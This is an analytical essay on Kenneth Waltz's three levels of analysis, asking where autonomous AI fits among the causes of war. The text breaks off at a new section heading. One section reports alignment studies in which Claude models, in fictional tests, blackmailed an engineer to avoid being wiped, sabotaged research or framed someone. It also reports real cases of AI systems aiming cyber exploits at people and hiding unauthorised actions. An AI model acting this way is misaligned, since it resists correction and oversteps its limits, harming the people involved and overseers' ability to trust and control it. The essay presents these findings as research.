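# Waltz's three levels of analysis and the place of autonomous AI among the causes of conflict

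## Waltz's three images of war and the idea of structural risk from AI

Students of international relations use three levels of analysis to sort explanations of war by where they place the main cause. It may lie in individual people, in the way particular states are organised, or in the international system, meaning the whole set of states and the conditions under which they deal with one another. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz introduced the best-known version of this scheme in *Man, the State and War* (1959). He had worked it out a few years earlier as a doctoral student at Columbia University, while trying to make sense of authors who reached opposite conclusions about the same subject.

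An autonomous AI pursues goals over many steps and chooses actions without a person approving each one. If governments and armies come to rely on such systems and a crisis turns into a war, it is not obvious where the AI's share of the blame belongs in Waltz's scheme. The AI might resemble a rash general, a badly designed ministry, a new power in its own right, or a change in the conditions that every power faces. The remedy depends on which it is, because a government can dismiss a rash general but cannot end an arms race that way.

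### Human nature, bad states and anarchy

Waltz asked where the major causes of war lie. He found the answers in Western political thought "bewildering in their variety" and put them under three headings: within man, within the structure of the separate states, and within the state system. He called each heading an "image" of international relations and numbered them in that order. An image specifies only where the cause lies, so someone who thinks people are incurably wicked and war will never end shares the first image with someone who thinks a generation of good schooling would end it.

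Where the causes of war lie matters because every plan for peace assumes something about them. If human wickedness causes war, for example, rewriting constitutions will not do much good. Waltz compared many peace plans to removing the appendix of a patient with infected tonsils, which helps little however skilled the surgeon. He added that both organs may be infected and that removing only one may kill the patient, a complication that people who borrow his scheme tend to forget.

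The first image blames war on human nature, and the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza represents it well. Spinoza held that people always act to preserve themselves. People guided by reason would see that they need each other's help to do this, so a society of reasonable people would live in harmony and need no government. But he thought that actual people follow their passions. Each wants to be first, and takes more pride in the harm he has done than in the good. Spinoza expected no remedy, but others who also blame human nature have been more hopeful. William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, thought that warlike drives could be diverted but not removed. He proposed drafting the world's young people to mine coal, build roads and wash dishes instead of doing military service.

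Waltz objects that the same human nature has to account for everything people do, including charities and Sunday schools. He remarked that human nature may have caused the war of 1914, but by the same token it caused the peace of 1910. Because human nature was present in both years, it cannot explain why there was war in one and peace in the other. *Anarchy and War* (Pechlivanis, 2012) later used Waltz's remark against him.

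The second image blames the internal make-up of states. Kant's version begins with individuals, who in his view cannot behave morally until a government with judges and police makes it safe for them to do so. States stand towards one another as individuals did before there was any government. Kant nevertheless feared that a world state would turn into a despotism, so he proposed another way out: states should become republics, and the republics should then obey a common law of their own free will, with no force behind it. The peace remedy is to spread the right kind of government. (Marx and Woodrow Wilson offered remedies of the same type with different ideas of what the right kind was.)

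Waltz thought Kant inconsistent for arguing that individuals need an enforcer to behave well, then asking states to do so without one. He also had historical evidence. In 1849 the English liberal politician Richard Cobden told an audience in Leeds that self-governing peoples would check any government that wanted war. Within a few years England, which nobody had attacked, was fighting Russia, and in 1857 Cobden lost his seat in Parliament because he opposed war. In his preface to the book's 2001 edition, Waltz stressed a more uncomfortable difficulty. If democracies are the only peaceful states, then almost any means of making other states democratic looks justified, including war.

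Waltz's third image locates the cause of war in the system of states itself. States live in anarchy, which here means that no authority above them can enforce their agreements or protect them from one another, not that there is disorder. Rousseau, Waltz's main authority for the third image, argued that this condition makes war always possible, whatever the states are like. Even a well-governed republic pursues what is good for itself, which may be bad for its neighbours. A government that would prefer peace may still attack, because it has no guarantee that its neighbour will not attack first.

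Rousseau's remedy, which follows from the diagnosis, was a federation of all the important powers, with a legislature whose laws bound every member, an armed force able to compel obedience, and no right to leave. But such a federation may have to fight wars to enforce its law on whole states. Waltz thought world government was a logically unassailable answer to world war but could not be achieved in practice. He warned that people who tried to set one up might die in the attempt, or succeed and find that they had built a tyranny.

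### The stag hunt and two senses of "cause"

Rousseau's reasoning is clearest in a story about people who have not yet formed a society. Five hungry men, who can barely speak to one another, happen to meet. A fifth of a stag would feed each of them, so they agree to trap one together. Then a hare comes within reach of one man. It would feed him just as well, so he grabs it, and the stag escapes.

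Spinoza would have said that the man's passion overcame his reason. Waltz, following Rousseau, thought that this explanation missed the difficulty of the man's position. The man can reason that he would gain in the long run if the group learned to cooperate. He can also reason that if he lets the hare go, his neighbour may leave his own post to chase it, and then the man will have neither hare nor stag. To stay at his post, he needs to be confident that each of the other four sees things as he does and will stick to the plan.

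A little arithmetic, which is not in Rousseau, shows how fast that confidence drains away. Suppose the man thinks each of the others 90 per cent likely to stay put, and suppose their choices are independent. The chance that all four stay is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66,

or about two in three. The hare is certain. Suppose now that one of the four becomes perfectly reliable. The chance rises to 0.9³, about 73 per cent, and the man still faces better than a one-in-four risk of going hungry. Nobody in the story has to be wicked or stupid for the hunt to fail, and reforming one hunter does not do much to save it.

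"Cause" can mean two things here. The hunger and the passing hare are what Waltz called efficient causes, which bring about this particular failure. The lack of anything to hold the men to their bargain is a permissive cause. It produces no failure by itself, but it allows any passing hare to cause one.

Waltz illustrated the distinction with bank robbery. Explaining a particular robbery requires looking at the robber's motives and circumstances, because wanting a million dollars is not enough to make a person rob a bank, and some people never would, however lax the police. But if the police grew weaker, anyone could predict more robberies, other things being equal, without knowing anything about the individual robbers. Waltz explains war the same way. If state B attacks state A because A has something B wants, that desire is the efficient cause. The permissive cause is that nothing stops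 B from taking the risk or, in Waltz's much-quoted summary, that "wars occur because there is nothing to prevent them."

The efficient cause of a war sometimes grows out of the permissive one, and this is probably the most useful part of the analysis for thinking about new technology. Suppose A attacks B now only because it fears that in ten years B will be too strong to resist. A's fear is the efficient cause of the war, but A has that fear only because nobody could protect it ten years from now, which is the permissive cause. Waltz saw that weapons could produce such situations at short notice. A state that briefly gained a decisive military advantage might be tempted to use it before losing it, and the more it feared its rival, the greater the temptation would be.

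Waltz wrote that the immediate causes of every war must be acts of individuals or states, so he did not claim that anarchy causes wars on its own. He concluded that the third image describes the framework of world politics, while the first and second describe the forces at work inside it. An analyst needs to know the forces to explain why a government acted as it did, and the framework to predict what those forces will lead to. A large country that turns pacifist may make the world safer or bring the next war closer, depending on what everyone else is doing at the time. Waltz's example was the 1930s, when the Western democracies grew more inclined to peace and Hitler grew more belligerent.

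### From images to structure

Waltz first called his three headings "levels of analysis", the name most people still use. In the 2001 preface, he explained that his wife had persuaded him to use "image" instead and that he had come to think it more accurate. People who talk of levels can easily treat the choice among them as a matter of convenience. An image is a picture of how the world works. Nobody can see international politics directly, so explaining it requires filtering some things out and concentrating on what seems fundamental. Assigning AI to one image rather than another therefore makes a claim, which could be wrong, about what matters most.

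Singer (1961), in *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations*, argued more generally that an observer must choose between studying the parts and studying the whole, and that either choice distorts the result, as any flat map distorts the globe. Observers who study the whole system tend to exaggerate its influence on states and to treat states as identical, while those who study single states tend to exaggerate the differences among them.

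The 1959 book had spoken rather loosely of "the state system". Waltz tightened this up in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which defines a political structure by three things:

- its ordering principle, which is hierarchy where somebody has authority over the rest and anarchy where nobody does;
- the differentiation of functions among its units;
- the distribution of capabilities across those units.

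A unit is an actor whose position relative to the others helps make up the system, and for Waltz the units of international politics are states. In his account, only the distribution of capabilities changes much. The ordering principle has been anarchy for as long as there have been separate states, and states do not differ in function, since each taxes, polices and defends itself. So the structure changes with the number of great powers, which specialists call the system's polarity. Donnelly (2023), in *The Tripartite Conception of Structure*, observes that scholars of international relations still largely take the three-part definition for granted, but argues that it describes political structures neither accurately nor fruitfully.

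The definition deliberately leaves out nearly everything about the states themselves. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Waltz compared his approach with the economic theory of markets, which can predict how firms will respond to a given kind of market without a theory of what goes on inside them. As evidence, he contrasted two crises whose different outcomes he attributed to the number of great powers rather than the temperament of anyone in Berlin or Washington. In 1914 there were several great powers of roughly equal weight, and Germany could not let Austria-Hungary collapse because it would then have stood alone in the middle of Europe. When Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow. In 1956 there were two great powers. When Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, the United States could dissociate itself from the attack and put heavy financial pressure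 on one of these allies, because American security hardly depended on either of them.

Waltz inferred from cases like these that the main danger is miscalculation in a world of several great powers and overreaction in a world of two. He judged overreaction the lesser evil. A structural theory in his sense offers only a tendency like this, derived from the number of great powers and the assumption that states want at least to survive. None of the three parts of his definition of structure includes technology.

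### What the critics leave standing

In *Understanding Man, the State, and War*, Suganami (2009) reexamined the 1959 book and argued that Waltz reached his third-image conclusion through several conceptual and logical errors. Suganami traced part of the problem to a more fundamental source, the attempt to fit three rival estimates of the main cause of war into a single picture of world politics.

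As Pechlivanis explains in an essay written at Aberystwyth University, saying that wars happen because something is missing makes sense only if supplying it would make war impossible. Suganami called such a thing an "anti-war device" and denied that one could exist. World government would not qualify, Pechlivanis points out, because countries with governments also have civil wars. Suganami also accused Waltz of unfairly reserving the term "permissive cause" for the international system. If the absence of a barrier to war counts as a permissive cause, then its absence in human beings and in constitutions should count too.

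Pechlivanis adds that Waltz's remark about 1910 and 1914 also counts against his own appeal to anarchy. Anarchy, like human nature, was present in both years. If a constant cannot explain why one year was peaceful and the other was not, then anarchy cannot explain it either.

In *What's wrong with these pictures?* (*Journal of Strategic Security*), Rolf (2025) compares Waltz's two books and finds a related fault. In 1959 Waltz dismissed agency as the underlying cause of war because agency is constant and so cannot explain why war comes and goes. In 1979 he dismissed it because it varies too much to explain why war keeps recurring. Rolf calls this contradiction fatal and argues that it still confuses the debate about the causes of Russia's war against Ukraine.

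The demand for an anti-war device seems too strict. Police forces make bank robbery rarer without making it impossible, and Waltz himself granted that an ineffective world government would face civil wars. His phrase "nothing to prevent them" survives the objection if it is read as a claim about likelihood, namely that there will be more violence without enforcement, other things being equal. Suganami could fairly answer that this claim is weaker than the one Waltz often seems to make. The contradiction Rolf alleges also looks less than fatal, because one can believe both that human nature is constant, which is plausible, and that the governments and economies of states vary, which they plainly do. It would be a mistake to group human nature and these features of states together as "agency" and conclude that the two arguments have jointly ruled agency out.

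The charge of favouritism is fair. Restraints on violence can be present or missing in a leader's character or a country's constitution as well as in the relations among states, so the logic doesn't reserve the permissive role for the system. The objection about constants is also fair, with a qualification. Anarchy is constant, so it cannot explain why war came in 1914 and not in 1910, but the number of great powers does change, so a structural theory can still try to explain why some periods see more wars than others. That is the central question of the 1988 essay. Waltz had little to concede about particular wars, because he had already said in 1959 that Rousseau's analysis explains why war recurs but not why any given war happens.

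A modest version of Waltz's scheme is therefore still defensible. Anarchy helps explain why war remains possible, but explaining why a war broke out when it did requires looking at people and governments. The critics' reasoning also applies to causes other than anarchy, because anyone who proposes a cause should ask whether it was also present when nothing happened. If the same AI systems were running in the same ministries through two quiet years and then through a crisis, their presence alone does not explain the timing.

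### Accident, misuse and structure

Sixty years after Waltz's book, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, made a similar distinction for artificial intelligence. Most people who wrote about the dangers of AI at the time divided them into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses the technology to do harm, for instance by faking a video to disrupt an election or turning a small drone into a flying bomb. In an accident, the system does something its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accepted both categories but objected that they focus attention only on the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused the system or the system that failed, and so direct policy towards better engineering, ethical guidelines and the punishment of culprits.

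They proposed adding structural risk, in which a technology changes people's incentives and the environment in which they make decisions, so that even competent and well-meaning people make dangerous choices. Their historical example is the European railways before 1914, which worked as intended and were not misused. According to one prominent account of how the First World War began, which historians still dispute, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. In this account, that pressure helped to start and widen a war that many governments entered for defensive reasons.

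Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risk from misuse and accident by asking what would happen if a single agent behaved differently, for example if a malicious user lost access to the tools or an engineer took more care. If the danger would largely go away, it was a matter of misuse or accident. If the risk would stay about the same, its source is structural. They compare the structural case to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. The stag hunt also fits the structural case, since perfecting one hunter raised the chance of success only from 66 to 73 per cent.

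In their account, influence runs in both directions. AI can alter the situation that governments face. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the weapons a country could still fire after absorbing an attack. If AI made it much easier to find submarines and mobile missiles, a country might fear losing those forces and feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. This closely resembles the preventive war that Waltz described, since the fear again comes from the lack of any protector.

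The situation can also shape what people do with AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars was involved in a fatal crash, and commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They worried that over-sensitive braking would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

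In the Uber case, one engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might well have saved a life, so by the one-agent test the crash looks like an ordinary accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat it as evidence of structural pressure, which is consistent only if the test applies to crashes in general. Another engineer under the same pressure would probably have switched the brake off too. In Waltz's terms, the switched-off brake is an efficient cause of one crash, while the commercial pressure, with no regulator strong enough to counter it, is a permissive cause of crashes like it.

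The test has other limits. If two saboteurs each plan to release the same malicious program, stopping one of them would not reduce the danger, yet nobody would call the danger structural. The test also overlooks the size of the agents. In a world of two great powers, a change in one power's intentions could greatly alter the risk of war, although a two-power world is as structural as anything in Waltz's theory. Finally, the test assumes that one can count the agents, which may be difficult when thousands of copies of one AI model are running at once.

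The word "structure" causes more confusion than any of these, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe use it more broadly than Waltz does. They mean the environment and its incentives, including market competition, career worries and liability law. Waltz means anarchy, the functions of states and the distribution of capabilities among them. The pressures on Uber's engineers arose inside one company in one country, so if they belong anywhere in his scheme, they belong with the internal make-up of states. Even the nuclear example fits his definition imperfectly, because the vulnerability of certain weapons changes while anarchy and the number of great powers stay the same. A risk can therefore be structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense without having anything to do with Waltz's third image.

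The two senses are most alike where no regulator exists. Legislatures and courts can change the incentives for every company in a country at once, but nobody has that authority over countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and left it at an operational disadvantage, "because they're operating at machine speed." Rousseau's hunters reasoned the same way about the hare. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore favour norms and institutions that change everybody's behaviour together, and they cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to show that rivals have sometimes managed this.

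### Four places for an autonomous AI

An autonomous AI could enter Waltz's scheme at four points. It would belong to the first image if it were an individual decision-maker, or close enough to one that its disposition mattered as a general's temper does. It would belong to the second image if it were part of the apparatus a state uses to make policy, like a general staff or an intelligence service, so that states with it behaved differently from states without it. It could also be a unit, an actor with its own capabilities that states and large firms have to reckon with as they do with one another. Or it could be a feature of the system, a condition that every government faces whatever any one of them decides, as the railways arguably were in 1914.

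The phrase "state level" can mean two different things when applied to AI. An AI that ranks targets for a defence ministry is at the state level because it works inside a state and affects what the state does. An AI that controlled its own money and computing power, and bargained with governments over them, would be at the state level because it acted like a state. Waltz's later term "unit level" does not resolve the ambiguity. The 1988 essay uses it for particular explanations of every sort, from the characters of the people involved to the interactions of states, so a "unit-level" cause need not be a unit. The two meanings also call for different evidence. Showing that an AI works as part of a state would mean comparing the decisions a government reaches with it and without it, while showing that an AI is a unit would mean finding out whether it could keep its resources after a government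 had decided to take them away.

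## The case for treating AI as an individual decision-maker

People who blame a war on a leader usually point to a bad temper or a serious mistake. Lopez and Johnson (2017), in *The Determinants of War in International Relations*, survey the psychology behind such explanations. People tend to be overconfident, and their overconfidence seems to grow once they stop deliberating and begin to carry out a plan. Researchers call this the Rubicon theory of war, and they see the pattern in Europe in 1914 and in Iraq in 2003. People also take greater risks when they believe they are losing, which fits Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941.

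The first-image case for AI is that if overconfidence matters in a president, it also matters in whatever does the president's estimating. An AI might overrate its own side's chances, mistake a rival's exercise for an invasion, or favour a quick strike over a slow negotiation. Any of these would push a government towards war, just as the same fault in a person would. The argument requires only that the system have a disposition, a lasting tendency to act in a certain way. The system need not be conscious, and the argument leaves open which thing counts as the actor when many copies are running. Waltz wrote that, on the first image, to say that a state acts is to mean that the people in it act, just as people say the pot boils when they mean the water does. By the same reasoning, a system that estimates, recommends and gives orders is part of what acts when a state acts.

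### Judgement without a body

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, gave a reason to expect a machine's faults to differ from a general's. In *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018), he described human strategy as a product of evolution, made up of conscious and unconscious habits that our ancestors acquired under the constant threat of violence. A machine has no such ancestry and no body to protect, so Payne expected it to reason differently about when to attack or escalate. He thought such machines would change strategy itself rather than just serve as another weapon.

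If he is right, the first image needs to be amended rather than abandoned. Spinoza's complaint that passion overrules reason would not apply to a machine without passions. But such a machine would also lack the fear of dying in war, which has probably prevented some wars.

Language models make the contrast less clear because developers train them on an enormous body of human writing. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model fell back on patterns from that writing where its safety training left gaps. They suspected science fiction about badly behaved AIs in particular. Part of their remedy was to train the model on stories in which an AI sets healthy boundaries and stays calm in difficult conversations. A system with no physical fear response could still reason like a frightened officer if it had learned from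 enough memoirs by frightened officers.

### Adviser, delegate and commander

How much an AI's disposition matters depends on its role. An adviser recommends and a person decides. A delegate acts alone within limits a person has set. A commander decides on the use of force without needing anyone's approval.

Waltz's first image, which traces war to the nature and behavior of individuals, applies almost entirely to an AI with a commander's authority. Such an AI would hold a position like Napoleon's, and every argument about the temperament of rulers would apply to it, subject to Payne's amendment.

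Simple delegates already exist. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) describes the US Navy's Mk 48 torpedo. The crew chooses a target and enters search limits to keep the weapon away from other ships. If the torpedo detects something else inside those limits, it homes in on that without checking with anyone. A torpedo doesn't really have a temperament, but a more capable delegate could have one that affects which action it chooses within its limits.

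Some of the actions an AI system is allowed to take by itself can alarm a rival. Price and colleagues, all American officers, imagine a war in the South China Sea in 2024. In their scenario, a Chinese system called AMAS has no authority over lethal weapons but may ready logistics, cyber and space systems by itself. AMAS readies these systems after a collision with a Vietnamese fishing vessel sinks a Chinese ship. The American system, EARS, reports this activity and assesses that China may be considering a lightning strike. China and the United States fight a limited nuclear war within two hours of the collision.

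EARS only advises, so its temperament matters to the extent that people follow its recommendations. Its misperceptions probably matter more, since a leader who rejects a recommendation may still accept the picture of the enemy that came with it. The story supports the worry about misperception better than the worry about temperament. Neither machine is bloodthirsty, and both do roughly what their designers wanted, but each misreads the other.

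### Whether the constancy objection lapses

Waltz's main objection to the first image was that human nature is the same in years of war and years of peace. He compared people who cite it to a runner who says he lost a race because he ran too slowly, which is true but doesn't help his trainer. Waltz wrote that a search for causes is an attempt to account for differences. Lopez and Johnson put the frequency of war at about one in 14,000 pairs of states per year. Human nature is present in all of those pairs, so it doesn't explain why one goes to war and the rest don't.

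Unlike human nature, AI dispositions differ from one model to the next, and developers can change them. Suppose a government replaces its model with a more aggressive one in March and blunders into a war in May. The replacement might explain the timing, which a constant human nature could not. Researchers could test this by running both models through the same simulated crisis hundreds of times. American experts trying to predict how Khrushchev would react could only study his personality from a distance.

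So the objection no longer rules out first-image explanations in general, but it still applies to some. Between updates, a model is more constant than any minister, since it does not age, fall ill or lose an election, so its presence alone cannot explain why a war starts when it does. The objection would also apply if the great powers all used the same model, or models that had learned similar dispositions from similar text, because a shared disposition would not explain why one pair of states fought and another did not.

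Lopez and Johnson's answer for human beings also helps with an unchanging model. They point out that newer psychological theories describe where and when a bias grows stronger or weaker, so the variation comes from the circumstances. A window pane is equally brittle all year, yet its brittleness helps explain why a stone broke the window and not the door. In the same way, a model's fixed readiness to escalate could explain why one government escalated in a crisis where another, with a different model, held back, while the crisis would explain the timing. However, the more the circumstances explain, the less the explanation belongs to the first image alone.

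Waltz's objection that human nature is constant does not apply to the temperaments of particular rulers, which vary. His objection about rulers was that nobody had a workable way to reform them or keep the bad ones out of office. Developers, by contrast, produce an AI's disposition, though whether they can produce the one they want is partly an experimental question.

### How far training changes a disposition

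Kutasov and colleagues tested AI models with fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI with a strong goal learns from company emails that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it, and that Kyle is having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model blackmailed him. Other tests gave the model the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time, averaged over the three kinds of test.

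They first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent.

A different kind of training, using conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice, did as well with a twenty-eighth of that larger quantity of data. Its success depended mostly on the quality of the advice. In one stage of preparing the data, Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave. Without this stage, the rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training.

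These are large changes, but a test score can mislead. Training on near-copies of the test did not improve the model's results on separate audits of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, which might matter to a defence ministry that gives its systems code names.

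Kutasov and colleagues traced the trouble mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. That was enough for a model that mostly talked, but not for one that could act. A good record as an adviser is therefore weak evidence about how the same model will behave as a delegate. Practice in giving advice did improve the model's conduct when it acted, as long as the advice dealt thoughtfully with hard ethical choices.

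Seven months later, a colleague at Anthropic was less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly." Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This may make it harder to check whether training worked, because people who read the model's written reasoning may learn less about why it acted.

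Lindsey also mentions recent cases outside fictional dilemmas in which Claude and other AI systems aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Explaining such a case often requires working out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its circumstances led to the decision.

The findings are compatible because some training carries over to very different situations and much of it does not. Nobody can yet reliably predict which training will carry over. Kutasov and colleagues concede that they do not fully understand why their best methods work, and none of their tests involved a war.

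Trying to change an AI's dispositions is at least becoming easier. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic had Claude devise and carry out training against ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. For each, Claude found a fix that raised scores on the target benchmarks without making the models less capable. But given what happened with near-copies of the blackmail test, a better score on the target benchmark may not mean a better disposition.

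### Alignment as a plan for peace

Developers may learn to change AI dispositions reliably. Waltz devoted his third chapter to the many psychologists, psychiatrists and anthropologists of the 1940s and 1950s who hoped to do the same for human beings and so reduce war. One of them wanted to plant a thousand social scientists in the Soviet Union, disguised as Russians, to find out what the public was thinking. The psychologist Gordon Allport wanted delegates to the United Nations to walk through a nursery-school playground on the way to their meetings.

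The proposal most similar to alignment was that mental health experts should help keep unfit leaders out of power. Waltz allowed that this might screen out people like Hitler and Mussolini, and perhaps a few members of Congress. But he asked who would persuade every government to adopt the scheme, and what the others should do if a new Hitler passed one country's screening, since they could hardly start a preventive war because of a psychological test.

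Waltz repeatedly found reformers mistakenly assuming that people who know how to end war are able to end it. Reforming people would take too long, and the reformers could not make governments cooperate. Many of their plans assumed the cooperation they were supposed to bring about, so "their effectiveness begins immediately after the problem is solved."

Aligning AI is much faster than reforming people. E. F. M. Durbin, one of the more sober writers Waltz discussed, thought that raising a less aggressive generation would take so long that half a dozen wars would destroy us first. Kutasov and colleagues describe improvements in alignment that took months. There may also be fewer minds to reform, if a handful of companies supply AI to most of the world's governments.

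Alignment doesn't settle who does the reforming either. Kutasov and colleagues found that the model misbehaved more often when given a short instruction to stop at nothing in pursuit of its goals. A ministry that wants a ruthless adviser may be able to get one with a similar instruction.

Rivals also matter because, as Waltz concluded, a solution that is rational if nearly everyone adopts it may be worse than useless for a minority. He borrowed an example from the anthropologist Margaret Mead, who had found that adolescence was less troubled in Samoa than in the United States, partly because Samoans were more relaxed about the body. If all American families followed the Samoan practice, their children would presumably be happier. But if only a few families tried it, they would probably do harm, because their children would still live among disapproving neighbours. In his 2001 preface, Waltz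 set a stricter requirement for states, writing that reliable peace under anarchy would require "the uniform and enduring perfection of all of them."

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Two rivals each rely on an AI, and in a given crisis each AI has a 20 per cent chance, independently of the other, of bringing about a first strike. The chance of war is

1 − (0.80 × 0.80) = 36 per cent.

One side now retrains its AI until the chance is only 2 per cent. The risk of war falls to

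1 − (0.98 × 0.80) ≈ 22 per cent,

and nearly all of what remains comes from the other side. If both retrain, the risk falls to about 4 per cent. But suppose that the unreformed side hears of its rival's new restraint and grows bolder, so that its own chance of striking rises to 35 per cent. The risk of war is then

1 − (0.98 × 0.65) ≈ 36 per cent,

and the reform has achieved nothing. Waltz quoted two social scientists who feared this effect among nations, having watched the reluctance of some to fight encourage aggression by others.

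A reform that makes an AI reluctant to fight may embolden the rival, but one that makes it more accurate does not. Whatever its rival is using, a government benefits from an AI that no longer mistakes a collision at sea for the start of an invasion, and from one that stays within its authority. Much of alignment is reform of this kind, so the comparison with the older peace plans is partly unfair. But an AI that faithfully did what its user wanted would also serve an aggressive ruler, so alignment of that sort could prevent unintended wars more easily than deliberate ones.

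Waltz preferred to work around causes that nobody could remove. He pointed out that Frank Lloyd Wright designed a hotel in an earthquake zone without first asking for earthquakes to be abolished. The equivalent for AI is to accept that a system's dispositions are unreliable and give it no authority beyond advising.

### An adviser without authority

If withholding authority from an AI works, it also threatens the whole first-image case, because an adviser that cannot order anything does not seem to be a decision-maker. In the fictional war, the Americans made sure that EARS could not release a lethal weapon, and leaders on both sides authorised the attacks. On a first-image account, those leaders would then be to blame, and the AI would be only an instrument.

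Proponents reply that people come to follow advice that is usually right. Price and colleagues compare a leader's trust in such a system to that of a driver who does not know how a map application found a route but knows that its routes are normally good. The investment company Man Group at first kept an automated trading system in quarantine because its engineers could not explain the system's trades. Consistent profits in test runs, rather than an explanation of every trade, led the company to use it widely.

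A simple formula shows what reliance does. Let *r* be the share of occasions on which a leader just follows the machine, *a* the chance that the machine recommends a strike, and *h* the chance that the leader would strike on his own judgement. The chance of a strike is then

*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *h*.

If *a* is 20 per cent and *h* is 5 per cent, a leader who follows the machine one time in ten has a 6.5 per cent chance of striking, rising to 18.5 per cent for a leader who follows it nine times in ten. When *r* reaches 1, the adviser is in effect the commander. The formula probably understates the machine's influence, because even a leader who overrules it may be relying on its account of what the enemy is doing.

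Nobody knows how large *r* would be in a nuclear crisis. Price and colleagues offer a story and some analogies but no measurements, and a bad trade does far less harm to a fund than a bad war does to a country. Leaders do sometimes overrule confident advisers. In October 1962 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured an air strike on Cuba, but Kennedy chose a blockade.

But Kennedy had several days to think. In the fictional war, Chinese leaders approve a pre-emptive strike five minutes after the Americans raise their threat level, and AMAS has already prepared the plan of attack. Price and colleagues suggest that international rules might forbid such systems from even recommending a strategic attack. Such a ban would have little point if leaders could be relied on to weigh the recommendations.

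## The case for treating AI as part of a state's internal make-up

Whether anyone weighs a machine's recommendation depends partly on the leader's character. It also depends on who else sees it, whose consent the leader needs and who has to carry out the leader's orders. States differ in all of these, and Waltz's second image traces war to such differences. On this view, an AI matters because it changes how a state makes decisions and acts on them, much as a new constitution or a reorganised army would.

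Waltz put several kinds of explanation under this heading. Kant and Cobden blamed the form of government, while the English economist J. A. Hobson blamed the economy. Hobson argued in *Imperialism* (1902) that British workers earned too little to buy what British industry made, so the owners of capital looked for profits overseas and pressed the government to protect them by force.

Particular institutions can also be at fault. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser, hoping that Britain would keep France out of the war, told his chief of staff, Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and the staff had prepared for an attack in the west. An AI that drew up a ministry's plans could limit a leader's options in the same way.

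### What holds democracies back

Democracies have gone to war with many other states but rarely, if ever, with one another. Political scientists call this pattern the democratic peace. They agree more about the pattern than about its causes, and AI would affect some of the proposed causes much more than others.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that if a government needs its citizens' consent to start a war, they will hesitate to give it, because they will have to fight the war, pay for it and repair the damage. Autonomous forces weaken this restraint, since a government that sends machines loses fewer soldiers. But citizens would still bear the taxes and debts, and enemy missiles could still kill them in their homes. Autonomous forces would therefore weaken the restraint far more in a war against a weak opponent than in a war against a strong one.

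Leaders seem to listen to voters. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites experiments in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, because they feared the political consequences of defying public opinion. This finding shows that voters can push a government into war as well as hold it back.

Fear of casualties is also a poor explanation for the democratic peace, because it would lead democracies to avoid war with everybody, and they don't. Peace among democracies may rest on something else. So if autonomous forces remove that fear, the most likely result is more wars between democracies and weak dictatorships.

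Soldiers can also restrain a government by refusing to fight. In late October 1918, while the German government was seeking an armistice, its admirals ordered the fleet out for a last battle against the British. The crews refused, the mutiny spread to Kiel, and within two weeks the Kaiser had abdicated. Autonomous ships would have sailed unless someone had trained them to refuse such an order. This restraint applies to dictatorships too, so autonomous forces could weaken one of the limits on rulers who never had to worry about voters.

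Legislatures restrain governments by slowing them down. When two democracies quarrel, neither can mobilise quickly or in secret, so both have time to negotiate. But a legislature can restrain only what counts as war. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air operations over Libya past the 60 days that American law allows for hostilities without congressional approval. It argued that the operations did not count as "hostilities", partly because no American ground troops were involved and few Americans were at risk. A president with autonomous forces could make that argument more often.

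Other scholars attribute peace between democracies to habit. Politicians who settle disputes at home by compromise expect politicians in another democracy to do the same. AI affects this less directly, though a government may trust those habits less if it can't tell how many of the other side's decisions people still make.

The last common explanation concerns information. Voters may punish an elected leader who makes a public threat and then backs down. Foreign governments know this, so they are more likely to believe the threat and less likely to stumble into a war by assuming it is a bluff. If few lives would be lost in a war, voters may not much care whether the leader carries out the threat, and it becomes less informative. A dictator could also use automation to gain some of the credibility that elections give to democratic leaders.

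### Ruling without broad cooperation

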